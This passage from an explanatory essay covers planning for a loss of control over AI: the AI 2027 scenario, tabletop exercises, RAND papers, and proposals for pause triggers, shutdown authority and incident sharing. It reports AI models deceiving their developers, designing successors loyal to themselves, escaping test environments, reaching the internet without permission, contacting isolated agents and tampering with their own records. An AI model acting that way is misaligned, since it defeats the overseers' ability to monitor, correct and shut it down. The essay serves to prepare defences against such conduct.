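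The scenario has two endings. If the committee races on, it makes superficial fixes until the warning signs disappear. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people, and AI kills nearly everyone within a few years. If the committee slows down, it restricts the model and brings in outside researchers, who confirm the deception. The company shuts the model down and builds safer ones, and humanity survives, though a very small group gains enormous power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not recommend the second course.

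*AI 2027* usefully shows how a reasonable committee could choose badly, because each person's argument for carrying on sounds sensible at the time. It is not evidence of how likely either ending is. The model is also misaligned in both endings, so the scenario shows the harm a missed alarm could do but not the harm from a false one.

Tabletop exercises, in which people play the leaders of companies and governments, test how people choose. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 sessions of one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*. They reported that AI races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

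RAND, an American research institute, ran exercises in which players advising the president faced deadly cyberattacks without knowing who or what was behind them. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or an AI system that nobody controlled. Real leaders could also struggle to identify who or what is behind an attack, as Hugging Face did when it went days without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

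Exercises are a good way to expose confusion, such as two officials who each think the other can order a shutdown. But they predict executives' decisions poorly, because players know a crisis is coming and don't stand to lose a fortune by stopping.

Published plans for a real loss of control over AI still lack detail. Researchers at RAND Europe proposed in 2025 that companies and governments agree in advance on warning signs, whom to alert and how to contain a system. Another RAND paper that year examined last resorts against an AI that had already spread: shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing other AI systems to hunt it. It found that all of them might fail and could do terrible damage. That is a strong argument for stopping early, while stopping would still do little harm.

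### What to settle beforehand

**Triggers.** Each developer should list the events that trigger an automatic pause, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, contacting agents it was meant to be isolated from, or tampering with its own records. OpenAI's staff had seen the first two by the end of June. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that now blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The list should also state what the developer must learn before restarting.

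**Authority.** The company should name who can stop each system at any hour, and who takes over if that person can't be reached. It should also choose outside advisers now, before an emergency gives it a reason to want a particular answer. The advisers should be able to analyse evidence against a suspect model without relying on that model. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it looked like hacking, and the company had to use an open Chinese model instead. It advises others to have a suitable model ready.

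AI companies need a tested way to shut down their models. OpenAI took ten days from the alarm on 19 July to find and stop the last known version of the models involved. It is now building tools that can halt every test of a given kind at once. A company could rehearse a shutdown every few months by timing how long it takes to stop every copy of a chosen model, with an embedded evaluator watching. Hospitals and other customers that can't do without AI should have a fallback, because otherwise company leaders will hesitate to shut a model down for fear of harming them.

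**Sharing warnings.** Anthropic's review shows that learning about one company's incidents can help another find its own. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 27 June, Anthropic might have found its incidents almost a month earlier. Developers need a confidential way to send such warnings within hours. Governments need one too, and the new channel between Washington and Beijing could provide it if both sides agree on what to report. A company that pauses should also be able to tell its rivals why, so that they can check for the same problem before trying to take advantage of the delay.
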